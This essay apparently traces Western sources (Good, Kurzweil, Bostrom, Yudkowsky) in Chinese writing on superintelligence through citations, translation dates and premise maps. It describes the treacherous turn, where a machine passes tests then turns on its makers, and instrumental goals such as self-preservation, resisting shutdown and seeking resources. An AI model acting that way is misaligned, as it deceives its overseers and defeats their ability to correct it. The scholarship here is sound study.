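# Western Sources in Chinese Philosophical Writing on Superintelligence: Evidence from Citations, Translation Dates and Arguments

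## The question, the Western arguments and the methods of tracing them

A superintelligence is a machine intellect that far exceeds human performance in nearly every field. Chinese philosophical writing on the subject asks whether machines could surpass, displace or destroy humanity. Most of it dates from 2015 or later, and its authors include philosophers and working scientists. English-language authors had discussed the prospect for decades by then, and two of them reached a very wide public. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, published *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* in 2014. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, predicts a "singularity" in 2045, after which machine-driven change will be too fast for humans to understand.

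When a Chinese text resembles an English one, the idea may have passed from one to the other (diffusion), or the Chinese author may have reached it separately (independent origin). Many texts will combine the two, since a writer can borrow a definition and develop the reasons independently. It is therefore better to judge the origin of each claim than of a whole text.

Evidence of borrowing comes from details that a writer would be unlikely to reach just by thinking about the subject, such as the year 2045 or a machine that turns the world into paperclips. The question of whether a machine smarter than its makers would obey them is weak evidence, because anyone who thinks about such a machine is likely to ask it. An argument may have a separate origin if the text predates its author's first contact with the Western source, or if it reaches the same conclusion from premises that the Western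 argument lacks. The absence of any mention of Bostrom is not evidence of either borrowing or a separate origin.

### The Western arguments in numbered premises

The standard argument for an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in machine intelligence caused by machines improving their own design, comes from a 1965 paper by the British statistician I. J. Good.

- G1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every human being in all intellectual activities.
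- G2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
- G3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself.
- G4. Each new machine can repeat the step, and the gains do not dwindle away.
- G5. So machine intelligence leaves human intelligence far behind, and the first such machine is the last invention people need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to control it.

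Good's argument depends on G4, though he did not state it explicitly. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats it as the open question and states it using a number borrowed from nuclear physics. Let *k* be the return on each round of self-improvement. In the simplest case, an improvement of size *d* makes possible another of size *kd*, which makes possible one of size *k²d*. The total approaches *d*/(1 − *k*) if *k* is below 1 and grows without limit if *k* is above 1. Yudkowsky sketches a "fizzle" below 1, a gradual speeding-up of the whole economy just above 1, and an explosion far above it. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Brundage (2015) quotes against Bostrom in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, thinks exponentially growing complexity may stall research. This objection challenges G4, so a Chinese author who raises it is addressing a claim the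 argument depends on, whatever the source.

Kurzweil's argument has a different engine.

- K1. Computing power grows exponentially, not linearly.
- K2. Any single technology levels off in an S-shaped curve, but a new curve starts after the old one, so the overall growth continues.
- K3. On this trend machines reach the human level in 2029.
- K4. The singularity follows in 2045.

K1 is Kurzweil's Law of Accelerating Returns, which Pearce (2020) summarises in the same terms in *Humans and Intelligent Machines*. The stacked curves and the two dates appear in *Superintelligence*, a long review by the AI researcher Goertzel (2015), who expects the gap between the dates to be well under sixteen years. Neither K1 nor K2 requires a machine that designs machines, so Yudkowsky warns against confusing Good's thesis with a general technological speed-up. English usage often confuses the two. Even Yudkowsky,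 Salamon and colleagues, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, write that later authors, including Kurzweil, renamed Good's explosion the Singularity. A Chinese text that merges the two ideas may therefore be following English usage.

Bostrom's case for danger in *Superintelligence* rests on two theses that *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) set out two years earlier. The first is the orthogonality thesis.

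- O1. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning.
- O2. Such skill can serve any final goal.
- O3. So more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal.

O3 is a claim about what is possible. Bostrom adds that O3 does not imply that giving a machine a chosen goal is easy, and he allows small exceptions, since a very simple system may lack the memory for very complex motives. The obvious philosophical objection is that a wise mind would see what is good and act on it. Bostrom grants, for the sake of argument, that there may be moral facts that move any fully rational agent. The thesis still holds if a machine can plan superbly but lack whatever faculty grasps those facts. To refute it, a critic has to show that skill at choosing means to ends itself brings benevolence.

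The second thesis is instrumental convergence.

- I1. Some intermediate goals help an agent reach almost any final goal, in a wide range of situations.
- I2. The more intelligent the agent, the likelier it is to recognise them.
- I3. So agents with very different final goals will probably pursue the same intermediate ones.

Bostrom names five instrumental goals: self-preservation, keeping one's present goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources. A machine whose only goal is to compute decimals of pi benefits from having more computers and energy, and from having no one around who might switch it off. *Superintelligence* combines the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses with a claim about power.

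- D1. The first superintelligence may gain a lead that no rival can resist, and become a "singleton", a single agent that decides everything at the global level.
- D2. By O3 its final goal may have nothing to do with human welfare.
- D3. By I3 it would probably seek resources without limit, and human beings consist of usable matter and depend on more of it.
- D4. So it could have both the power and a reason to destroy humanity.

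That would be an existential risk, a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential. D4 uses the word "could", but Goertzel complains that proponents, in informal discussion, often treat such worst cases as if the arguments had shown them to be likely. A retelling can easily lose the difference between "could" and "will", so it is worth recording which word a later text uses.

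Why not test the machine first? Bostrom's answer is the treacherous turn.

- T1. While a machine is weak, good behaviour serves its goals, whether those goals are friendly or not.
- T2. So good behaviour in tests does not reveal which goals it has.
- T3. Once it is strong enough, an unfriendly machine no longer needs to behave well.
- T4. So a machine can pass every test and then turn on its makers.

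The turn can begin without a plan to deceive. In the book's example, reprinted in the excerpt *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, a machine has the goal of making its sponsor happy. It gives useful answers and earns money until it becomes intelligent enough to work out that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve this goal better.

The last part of the argument concerns safety measures.

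- C1. Capability control limits what the machine can do.
- C2. Motivation selection shapes what the machine wants.
- C3. A machine cleverer than its keepers can get round many limits, so in the long run C2 matters more.

Bostrom divides motivation selection into four forms. Direct specification writes the desired values or rules into the machine. *Superintelligence 14*, a reading-group guide to the book, gives Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics as the famous example. Domesticity limits the machine to narrow goals. Indirect normativity gives it a procedure for working out the right values. Augmentation starts from a mind whose motives are already acceptable and makes it more intelligent.

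### No conscious machine required

None of these premises mentions consciousness. Bostrom's definition in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* leaves open whether a superintelligence "is conscious and has subjective experiences", and O1 defines intelligence by what a system can do. The instrumental goals do not require feeling either. People file tax returns for good instrumental reasons, for example, without any drive to do so. Bostrom avoids the word "drive", which Stephen Omohundro had earlier used for these goals, because it suggests a felt pull of the kind that willpower resists.

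D2 and D3 also do not require a superintelligence to be hostile to humans, only to be indifferent to them and have a use for what they are made of. Wilks (2019), a veteran of language-processing research, objects in the lecture *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* that Bostrom never explains why a superintelligence's values should be hostile to humans, and suggests that it might revere its creators as religions revere theirs. This objection would apply only to an argument that assumed hostility.

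Bostrom's argument does not assume that machines are conscious, so denying that they can be does not answer it without a further premise that pursuing goals requires consciousness. A warning that machines will become conscious and then rebel is a different argument, even in a text that cites his book.

### Dating, citation analysis and argument mapping

Dating compares a text with its author's exposure date, the earliest date by which the author can be shown to have met a Western source in any language or form. The publication date of a Chinese edition shows when a book became easy to read in China, but not when a given scholar first read it, and many Chinese academics read English. Some of the ideas were also in print before Bostrom's book. Bostrom (1997) defined superintelligence in a paper dated 10 December of that year, and the two theses appeared in the journal *Minds and Machines* in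 May 2012. Brundage records that Bill Gates and Elon Musk recommended the book and that a wave of opinion pieces misdescribed its claims, so a person could pick up the warning in a distorted form without reading the book. Dating can rule out a source that came too late, but it cannot show that an author used one that came early enough, and a printed date may be years later than the writing.

Wording sometimes shows which version of a source a text used. The 1997 definition has no sentence about consciousness, but the version that Bostrom (1998), in *FAQ*, posted to a mailing list on 4 August does. A Chinese text that repeats that sentence probably goes back to the later wording. The book says that the machine forms a singleton when it turns. The web excerpt omits those words, so a text that includes them did not get them from the excerpt. Page numbers can also help distinguish editions. Wilks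 puts the treacherous turn on page 144 and dates the book to 2016. The EA Forum's *Motivation selection method*, citing the 2014 edition, puts motivation selection on pages 138 to 143. The two must have used editions with different page numbers, because motivation selection belongs to a later chapter than the treacherous turn.

Citation analysis counts and classifies the sources a text names, and records what each one is cited to support. A missing citation does not prove independence, because essays and lectures often carry no notes and a writer may forget where an idea came from. An author may also name a famous book in the first paragraph and then argue from something else, so a citation does not prove influence. Citations can also be second-hand. Good's passage, for example, ends with a proviso about docility, which Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever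 invent*, notes is frequently omitted from quotations. Yudkowsky and History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* both stop before the proviso, while Bostrom's book keeps it. A Chinese author who cites Good's 1965 paper and stops at the same place may well have copied the quotation from someone else. But so many people have cut it there that the cut does not identify a particular source, and the author could also have made the same cut independently.

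Argument mapping breaks a text into premises and conclusions and compares them with another text's. It can find borrowing where there are no notes, and differences where the notes suggest agreement. Its weakness is that the results depend on how the mapper words the premises. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, which reconstructs Bostrom's case premise by premise, concedes that many of the premises could be put slightly differently and that Bostrom might prefer other wording. Premises as broad as "machines will be powerful, power is dangerous" make every warning match every other, while sufficiently specific premises leave no matches at all. A good match may also point to the wrong source. Goertzel finds nearly all of the core ideas in Bostrom's book earlier or at the same time in Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings, so a text that matches Bostrom closely will often match Yudkowsky too.

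### Common sources

Two texts can also agree because both derive from a third. The timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a post by the researcher Luke Muehlhauser (lukeprog, 2012), shows how many of these ideas were in circulation before Bostrom wrote. In 1863 Samuel Butler feared that machines would become the dominant power on Earth. In a 1947 story by Jack Williamson, robots ordered to guard people from harm interfere with every part of human life. In 1951 Turing expected that machines would take control at some stage. Good described the intelligence explosion in 1959, six years before his famous paper. In 1970 he explained that an off switch would not be enough, because the machine could recommend its own operators and later replace them with robots. In Thomas Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P1* (1977), a program seeks resources, fakes its own death and grows in secret before it moves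 against people. This plot comes close to I3 and T1 to T4.

Much of this was also available to readers in China, along with Asimov, Hollywood films and the work of Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics. Films can spread an argument to people who have never read it. According to History of Information, Stanley Kubrick consulted Good for *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and Wilks sees HAL 9000, the film's murderous computer, as an influence on Bostrom's doom scenario. A Chinese author whose distrust of obedient machines came from HAL would have been influenced by the West, but perhaps not by Bostrom.

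Editors of old manuscripts face the same problem, and their method applies here. If the Chinese text and Bostrom share a detail that the older source lacks, direct borrowing from Bostrom becomes more likely. If the Chinese text includes details from the older source that Bostrom left out, it becomes more likely that both drew on that source. For example, presenting Asimov's three laws as a case of "direct specification" suggests the influence of Bostrom or of someone who had read him, whereas a mention of the laws alone suggests Asimov.

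### A scale of evidence

The strength of a clue is the probability of finding it if the author borrowed, divided by the probability of finding it if the author did not. Multiplying the prior odds of borrowing by this ratio gives the odds after seeing the clue. Suppose that nine in ten borrowed texts and eight in ten independent ones contain the claim that machines may disobey. The ratio is then about 1.1, and the clue barely changes the odds. If one in five borrowed texts and one in a thousand independent ones mention 2045, the ratio is 200. Nobody has measured such frequencies for Chinese texts, so the scale below only ranks the clues. Two clues from the same sentence should count as one.

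| Rank | What the text contains | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A quotation or close paraphrase with a page reference | It supports only the claim it is attached to; the author may have copied it from another work |
| 2 | A named author or title, without a page | The name may be an ornament |
| 3 | No name, but a distinctive term, example, date or inherited error | An intermediary may have supplied it |
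| 4 | The same premises in the same order, including a step the subject does not force | A common source may have the same order |
| 5 | A similar theme or conclusion | Separate authors often arrive at it |

A copied error can be better evidence of a source than a citation, since people cite books they have not read but seldom make the same mistake independently. For example, Bostrom's second form of motivation selection is domesticity, but the English blog summary *Bostrom on Superintelligence 6* (2014) lists it as "domestication", so a text that repeats this error may have drawn on the summary.

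Suppose a philosopher named Lin publishes an essay in Chinese in 2016. She argues that a machine able to improve itself will soon surpass its makers, and quotes Good on the last invention without giving a page number. She then imagines a traffic system ordered to end congestion. It obeys perfectly for years, and its operators give it more and more control, until one day it empties the city of people. Lin proposes either restricting what such systems can do or shaping their goals, and she lists four ways to shape their goals, with the English terms in brackets. She cites Good, Turing, Asimov and the *Zhuangzi*, a Daoist classic, but not Bostrom.

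Her general warning is at rank 5, so it is not evidence of borrowing. The traffic story is at rank 4 because it follows T1 to T4 in order, but Ryan's novel has nearly the same order. She invented the story herself, but this is only weak evidence that the argument is her own, because people who borrow an argument often make up a new illustration for it. The reference to Good is at rank 2. If the quotation leaves out the docility proviso, she probably did not take it from Bostrom's book. The four ways are at rank 3 because the problem does not require there to be four, or these particular four. If one of the bracketed terms is "domestication", the most likely source is the blog summary or something that copied it. The safety section is therefore borrowed, probably at second hand, but the origin of the warning is still uncertain.

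If a recording turned up of a 2010 lecture in which Lin already tells the traffic story, Bostrom's 2012 paper and 2014 book could not be the story's source. Omohundro's 2008 papers and Yudkowsky's essays still could be, and we would need to find out what Lin was reading in 2009. If a 2018 reprint of the essay also added a footnote citing Bostrom, with a page number, for the definition of superintelligence, the definition would move up to rank 1, but the traffic story's rank would not change.

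## When and how the Western texts reached Chinese readers

Kurzweil's best-known book took six years to appear in Chinese. Bostrom's took at most eighteen months, and a blog essay that drew on both writers' work took about a month. These delays limited what Chinese authors could have read in translation, but some people in China were reading the English originals well before the translations appeared.

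### Kurzweil's book: 2011 or 2013

The American publisher Viking issued *The Singularity Is Near: When Humans Transcend Biology* on 22 September 2005. China Machine Press published the translation, *奇点临近*, but Chinese authors give different dates for it. Zhai Zhenming and Peng Xiaoyun (2016), of the philosophy department at Sun Yat-sen University, give 1 October 2011 in a note to *"强人工智能"将如何改变世界* ("How Will 'Strong Artificial Intelligence' Change the World?"). The science journalist Yin Chuanhong (尹传红, 2015), who reviewed the book in *预言一种"深刻的变化"* ("Predicting a 'Profound Change'"), dates the first edition to March 2013.

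The Chinese edition of Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* first appeared in 2011, not 2013. On Douban, a Chinese site where readers rate and discuss books, the entry for the 2006 English paperback includes a reader's post from 6 October 2011 announcing that the Chinese edition is out. Douban also lists a 2011 edition from China Machine Press, and a Nanjing bookseller on AbeBooks offers a 373-page first edition from October 2011.

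Yin reviewed the 2011 translation, not a new one. Three education researchers, Liu Dun, Liu Jian and Xu Dongbo (2019), cite the 2011 edition in *风险预测与忧患深思* ("Forecasting Risks and Reflecting on Worries") and name its translators as Li Qingcheng, Dong Zhenhua and Tian Yuan. Yin names the same three. Yin probably had a later printing and mistook its date for that of the edition.

The evidence supports October 2011 but not an exact day. The Nanjing bookseller gives 10 October, which is four days after the Douban post. Chinese publishers often print only the year and month, so the seller may have repeated the month number as the day, and the "1" in Zhai and Peng's note may be an online bookshop's default day.

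Chinese readers could encounter Kurzweil's ideas before October 2011. Discussion of the English paperback on Douban began on 23 October 2009, and the reader who announced the translation had recommended the book there in April 2011. Yin also gives Chinese titles for two of Kurzweil's earlier books, *The Age of Intelligent Machines* and *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and quotes the second in Chinese on computers that come to match the complexity of the human brain. The quotation could come from a Chinese edition of that book, from an article, or from Yin's own translation. An author may therefore have encountered Kurzweil's ideas years before 2011.

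### Bostrom's book

*Superintelligence* came out in English on 3 July 2014, according to the EA Forum. CITIC Press in Beijing published the Chinese edition in 2015 as *超级智能：路线图、危险性与应对策略*, a close rendering of the English title and subtitle. Zhai and Peng, who cite it repeatedly, give the year but not the month or the translators. They cite the Kindle version by location instead of page number.

The Chinese edition is dated to 2015, without a month. An essay from 2016 could certainly have used it, but one from the spring of 2015 may have been written before the translation was on sale. In that case, the author's command of English is a better guide than the year.

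Chinese readers could also hear about Bostrom's *Superintelligence* without reading it. According to Wikipedia's article on the book, Bill Gates said in a March 2015 interview with Robin Li, the head of the Chinese search company Baidu, that he would "highly recommend" it. An author who names Bostrom in 2015 but attributes to him only a general fear of clever machines may know him only from such a recommendation.

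### Yudkowsky and Hawking in Chinese

Besides Bostrom's book, the argument about danger could reach China through a long paper by Eliezer Yudkowsky, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" (2006). The site of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, has a Chinese version, *人工智能作为全球风险中的积极和负面因素*. Its header gives the date of the English manuscript, 31 August 2006, but the translation is from 2008 or later. The header also lists the paper as already published in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection edited by Bostrom and Milan Ćirković that came out in 2008.

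The translator seems to have worked from the manuscript, because a cross-reference to another chapter still reads "pages XXX-YYY". The header uses the institute's old name, which the institute dropped in 2013. This is only weak evidence that the translation was made before 2013, because the translator may have copied the whole header.

The contents of Yudkowsky's paper matter more than its exact year, because it contains premises similar to several of those set out for Good and Bostrom. Yudkowsky cites Good for the intelligence explosion and illustrates the threshold at *k* = 1 with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. There *k* was 1.0006, and the reaction doubled in strength every two minutes. Past the equivalent threshold for AI, a machine's intelligence would grow at the speed of the machine rather than that of human research.

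Yudkowsky also separates ability from motive. He imagines someone who reasons that a superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, and concludes that the future will be full of cheesecake. This reasoning leaves out the premise that the machine would want to bake one. Predictions that a powerful AI will exterminate humanity or cure diseases leave out the same premise. His argument is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, because it implies that we can't infer a system's goals from its abilities.

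Yudkowsky's paper also contains something close to the treacherous turn. He considers a proposal to train machines to value human happiness by teaching them to recognise smiling faces. While such a machine is weaker than its programmers, it can produce smiles only by doing what they want. Once it is much stronger, it may fill the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiles and resist anyone who tries to correct it. Bostrom's example of the sponsor and the electrodes has the same structure. So when a Chinese text describes a machine that behaves well until it becomes powerful, Yudkowsky's paper is a possible source even if the author never read Bostrom. It is a likely source if the text also mentions the cheesecake, the smiles or Fermi's reactor.

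There is no comparable evidence that intelligenceexplosion.com, a website on the same subject, offered much in Chinese. Its bibliography, *参考书目* (2013), has a Chinese heading and a Chinese apology that the content exists only in English, followed by an English list that includes Good's 1965 paper and Yudkowsky's chapter. The entry's date, 5 March 2013, is when the page was created, not when any of it was translated. The page could still have led a reader to the English sources.

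Newspapers reached far more people. On 25 June 2014, *机器人"进化"卡在哪？* ("Where Is Robot 'Evolution' Stuck?") in Science and Technology Daily (科技日报) reported a warning that the physicist Stephen Hawking had given on American television that month. Hawking said that AI could become a real danger in the not too distant future, and that people should not look forward to fighting robots because the robots would win. The warning reminded the reporter, Liu Xiaoying, of films in which robots rule the world. Liu asked two Chinese researchers for their views.

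Zhao Shuying, who directed an institute for AI and robotics at Northeastern University in China, said she would give the same answer as Hawking. She noted that robots could already build other robots on production lines. Wu Xinyu of the Shenzhen Institutes of Advanced Technology disagreed, at least for the near future, because machines lacked creativity and imagination and nobody understood the brain well enough to give machines either.

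This exchange took place eight days before Bostrom's book came out in English, so neither researcher can have drawn on it, although both were responding to a Western warning. Zhai and Peng later drew on Hawking through a different source, his Huffington Post article, which they quoted in a note in the original English.

### An essay on WeChat and its critic

In January 2015 Tim Urban, who writes the American blog Wait But Why, published a long illustrated essay on superintelligence. A Chinese translation followed in February. It spread widely on WeChat, China's main messaging app, according to William Wang (王威廉, 2015), then a doctoral student in AI at Carnegie Mellon University. Wang attacked the essay that June in *奇点理论* ("Singularity Theory"), a column in the magazine of the China Computer Federation. The column's full title is a question about whether singularity theory is a scientific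 theory or junk science.

According to Wang, the translation circulated under the title "AI Reaches the Singularity: The Strongest Argument, a Trilogy". He complains that its charts were hand-drawn and had no sources or real data, and that it frightened ordinary readers with words like "time travel" and "superintelligence". He quotes its concluding comparison of the birth of a superintelligence to the arrival of an all-powerful God, and the question of whether this God will be kind. He writes that many people who finished it wondered whether humanity had anything left to do but wait for death.

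Wang treats the essay as a popular version of Kurzweil and never mentions Bostrom. But the essay's second part, Wait But Why's *Artificial Intelligence Revolution 2* (2015), begins with a quotation from Bostrom about a problem "on which quite possibly the entire future of humanity depends". If the translator kept the quotation, WeChat readers saw Bostrom's name in February 2015, perhaps before they could buy his book in Chinese. Some may also have thought that he and Kurzweil shared a single theory.

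Wang begins his attack on singularity theory by citing the US National Academy of Sciences, which defines a scientific theory as a well-supported explanation of some aspect of nature, built from facts, laws, inferences and tested hypotheses. Wang argues that singularity theory fails this test because it has no strict mathematical statement, no checkable measure and no repeatable experiments. He traces the idea to the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who predicted in 1993 that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. In Wang's view, Kurzweil relabelled this fiction as a theory, and it contributed nothing to AI research in the ten years after Kurzweil's book.

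Wang then questions Kurzweil's credentials. He reports that a search of papers from the AAAI, the main international AI association, found none by Kurzweil. He also disputes Kurzweil's claims to have invented speech synthesis and speech recognition, and credits researchers at Bell Labs, IBM and Carnegie Mellon instead. He cites Kurzweil's statement that he takes 250 supplement pills a day to live until the singularity, and adds that Kurzweil sells supplements to his followers.

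Wang then lists eight sales techniques, including playing on fear, borrowing from popular culture, quoting celebrities in place of evidence and using gullible journalists. He took the list, with credit, from *How Ray Kurzweil Sells His Junk Science*, an article Geoffrey James wrote for the American broadcaster CBS in 2010. All twelve works in Wang's reference list are in English, and he cites the English edition of Kurzweil although a Chinese one had been on sale for more than three years. This is natural for a student in Pittsburgh, but it means that both the theory and the case against it reached the federation's members from the United States.

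Wang says people have no need at all to worry about their safety. Speech recognition in 2015 often failed with children, old people and strong accents. One of his machine translation examples is an English text that reads "Translate server error", because someone had used the error message as the translation. Deep learning had brought no breakthrough in reasoning, logic or planning. He ends with a joke from the researcher Justine Cassell that nobody needs to fear the robots, because their batteries will be flat in twenty minutes.

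Wang's demand for a testable measure is a fair challenge to Kurzweil's dated forecasts. It is a much weaker objection to Good and Bostrom, whose arguments need neither a date nor an exponential curve, and Kurzweil's career is irrelevant to those arguments. The failures of 2015 showed only what machines could not do at the time. A Chinese reader who knew Bostrom only through Urban could easily have thought that Wang had refuted Bostrom as well as Kurzweil. The column also makes sources harder to trace, because anyone who read it learned about 2045 and the singularity from an article written to discredit both ideas.

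### After AlphaGo

In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and Chinese newspapers began to recommend books on the future of AI. On 6 April 2017 Science and Technology Daily, in *人工智能专家如何看待人类与机器的未来？* ("How Do AI Experts See the Future of Humans and Machines?"), warned readers who still knew nothing about AI that machines really would replace them. The books it recommended included translations of *The Master Algorithm* by Pedro Domingos and *The Emotion Machine* by Marvin Minsky, both well-known American AI researchers. It cited an endorsement from Bill Gates in recommending Domingos.

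CITIC, which had published Bostrom and Domingos, also published *未来简史* (2017), a translation of *Homo Deus* by the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari. Not every reference to Harari concerns superintelligence. Liu and colleagues, for example, cite page 164 of Lin Junhong's translation for the claim that AI will cause much more unemployment.

| Western text | Original date | Date in Chinese | Evidence and remaining doubt |
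|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's paper on AI and global risk | Manuscript 31 August 2006; book 2008 | 2008 or later | The header of Yudkowsky's Chinese version mentions the published book; it names no translator |
| Kurzweil, *The Singularity Is Near* | 22 September 2005 | October 2011 | A post of 6 October 2011 on the Douban entry for Kurzweil; Zhai and Peng and AbeBooks agree on the month; Yin's "March 2013" is probably a later printing |
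| Bibliography of intelligenceexplosion.com | 5 March 2013 | No Chinese version of the list | *参考书目* has only a Chinese heading and notice |
| Hawking's television interview | June 2014 | By 25 June 2014 | A report in Science and Technology Daily |
| Urban's essay on superintelligence | January 2015 | February 2015 | Wang's column four months later |
| Bostrom, *Superintelligence* | 3 July 2014 | 2015 | The notes of Zhai and Peng, which give no month |
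| Harari, *Homo Deus* | 2016 in English | 2017 | The catalogue entry for *未来简史* |

Other warnings could have reached Chinese readers by routes that are harder to date. Hugo de Garis, an Australian AI researcher, has predicted a war between supporters and opponents of intelligent machines, and James Barrat has also written in English about the danger of such machines. An author who read either could have reached conclusions like Bostrom's without using his book.

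### Traces of a translation

The Chinese edition of Kurzweil's book changes the subtitle from *When Humans Transcend Biology* to *当计算机智能超越人类*, "when computer intelligence surpasses humans". Yin gives it with the year 2045 in front. The English subtitle describes humans going beyond their own limits, which fits a book about the union of people and machines. Someone who knew only the Chinese title could think Kurzweil predicts human defeat, although he is an optimist who expects technology to reverse ageing and end poverty.

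The publisher may have borrowed the new subtitle from Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, whose subtitle, *When Computers Exceed Human Intelligence*, is much closer to the Chinese wording. Or the publisher may just have wanted a plainer description for the cover.

Either way, the change helps with tracing sources. A text that attaches "when computer intelligence surpasses humans" to *The Singularity Is Near* almost certainly depends on the Chinese edition, directly or through another Chinese work. The change also makes a mention of 2045 a little less informative. After October 2011 a writer could find Kurzweil's date in the title of a Chinese book, so mentioning it shows that the writer knew of his forecast but not that they had read the argument for it.

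Such changes build up, as a paper by Liu and colleagues shows. Yin had attached the Chinese subtitle to the original but still dated the book correctly to 2005. Liu and colleagues write that Kurzweil published it in 2011. The error comes from the China Machine Press edition of that year, which they cite in their reference list. They know the difference between a book and its translation, because the same paper gives the original dates of two books by the American media critic Neil Postman, 1985 and 1982. For Kurzweil, they evidently took the date from the edition they used, or copied someone who had done so.

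A mistake like this can make a borrowed idea look independent. Suppose a Chinese philosopher had predicted in 2009 that machines would overtake humanity in 2045. A historian who trusted the date in Liu and colleagues would conclude that Kurzweil's book came two years too late to be the source. But the book had been out in English for four years, and Chinese readers were already discussing it on Douban.

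The spelling of a name can also help show which translation a later author used. The CITIC edition, as Zhai and Peng cite it, spells Bostrom's name 波斯特洛姆. The translator of Yudkowsky's paper writes 博斯特罗姆 in some places and 博斯崔曼 in others. The first two are natural Chinese spellings that a later author could choose without copying. The third does not match the sound of the name, so finding it in a later text would be strong evidence that the author used that translation. The same translator also mistook "shriek", "whimper" and "crunch", Bostrom's labels for kinds of existential risk, for proper names and transliterated them.

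The essay's structure also changed on WeChat. Urban wrote it in two parts, but the title Wang reports describes a trilogy. A Chinese author who refers to Urban's three-part argument has probably read the WeChat version rather than the original blog.

A Western phrase could also reach Chinese readers without the argument behind it. In October 2015 China Machine Press, Kurzweil's Chinese publisher, published a book by Wang Hanhua, Liu Xingliang and Zhang Xiaoping whose title begins with *智能爆炸*, "intelligence explosion". According to the notice in *图书推介* (2016) ("Book Recommendations"), the book divides the history of the internet into four stages. In the last, robots that have become more human merge with humans who have become more mechanical to form a new kind of person. The notice does not mention machines designing better machines, the step Good's argument depends on. Wang, Liu and Zhang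 may have borrowed Good's phrase and given it a new meaning, or may have wanted a dramatic name for the spread of smart devices.

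## Chinese warnings up to spring 2015

A warning that appeared in Chinese before 2015 cannot come from the Chinese edition of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, but it may come from his English papers or older Western books. The earliest warning found so far is from 1963, and the man who recorded it thought it was nonsense.

### A robot revolt, reported in 1963

Xiong Maosheng (熊茂生), of the philosophy department at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou, completed a survey of foreign debates about thinking machines on 16 November 1963. The university's journal printed it twelve years later as *围绕"机器能否思维"的思想斗争* ("The Ideological Struggle over Whether Machines Can Think"). Xiong (1975) summarises a book called *机器人时代* ("The Age of Robots") without naming its author. In the book, people at first direct the robots, which gradually replace them in some lines of work and accumulate experience. Eventually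 the robots recognise their own "independence", seize the sources of energy, throw off human control, enslave their makers and finally destroy humanity.

The robots obey while they are weak and later seize a resource they need, much as in Bostrom's argument. But they never pretend to be loyal, and they revolt only after becoming self-aware, which Bostrom's argument does not require.

Xiong names Norbert Wiener, and two of his unnamed sources are recognisable. The "English mathematician" who expects people to speak of thinking machines by the end of the century is Alan Turing, writing in 1950. The "English scientist" who contrasts a "dead" mechanical model with the living mind is the philosopher J. R. Lucas, whose paper came out in 1961. Western arguments for and against thinking machines had therefore reached Guangzhou by 1963, directly or through translations.

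Xiong replied on Marxist grounds that a computer extends the brain as a telescope extends the eye, and that neither works without a person. He argued that matter can change form only under the right conditions, and that a lifeless machine lacks the conditions that produced the brain over a long evolution. He attributed the fear of robots to the class of those who feel it, claiming that Western intellectuals sense that capitalism is dying and mistake its end for the end of humanity.

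His account of how human thought arose does not rule out thought arising in other ways. It also does not affect an argument like Bostrom's, which requires only that a machine be good at choosing means to ends. The Marxist approach has lasted, however. Yuan Wei's *人工智能：统治人类还是服务人类？* ("Is Artificial Intelligence to Rule or Serve Human Beings?", 2021) also argues that whether AI serves society or endangers it depends on the mode of production.

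The philosopher Tong Tianxiang (童天湘) wrote about machine intelligence in the 1980s, and his work from that decade is an obvious place to look for an early Chinese argument. Searches for his name found none of these writings, so their exact dates, arguments and sources remain unchecked. They cannot yet be used as evidence for borrowing or for independent origin.

### Liu Yidong's ruin-causing knowledge

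Liu Yidong (刘益东), a historian of science at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, more plausibly developed his argument independently, but it concerns dangerous knowledge in general. In *科技重大风险与人类安全危机* ("Huge Scientific Risk and Human Security Crisis"), Liu Yidong (2020) writes that he proposed the concept of "ruin-causing knowledge" (致毁知识) in 1999. He means the core principles and techniques that people could use to make weapons of mass destruction, or anything else that leads to a devastating catastrophe. His examples are nuclear fission, chain reactions, recombinant DNA and gene editing, but not AI.

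His argument has four premises.

- L1. The good and bad effects of the most powerful technologies do not cancel out. Nuclear medicine does not make up for a nuclear war.
- L2. Knowledge cannot be unlearned. A state can destroy its warheads but not the knowledge of how to build them.
- L3. Knowledge tends to be used, and competition makes the most destructive kind the hardest to leave alone.
- L4. Research feeds on itself and does not stop at a convenient point.
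- L5. So under the present Western model of development ruin-causing knowledge keeps accumulating, and a catastrophe must come sooner or later.

These premises alone do not justify the "must" in L5. If the chance of catastrophe is 1% every year, humanity has about a 37% chance of surviving a century, and that chance keeps falling towards zero over longer periods. But if the annual chance starts at 1% and halves every year, humanity has about a 98% chance of surviving for ever. Liu therefore has to show that safety measures cannot improve fast enough. He lists ten "loopholes" in existing defences, one of which is that ethical codes do not bind every laboratory. For instance, an American team went to Mexico to carry out a "three-parent baby" procedure banned in the United States.

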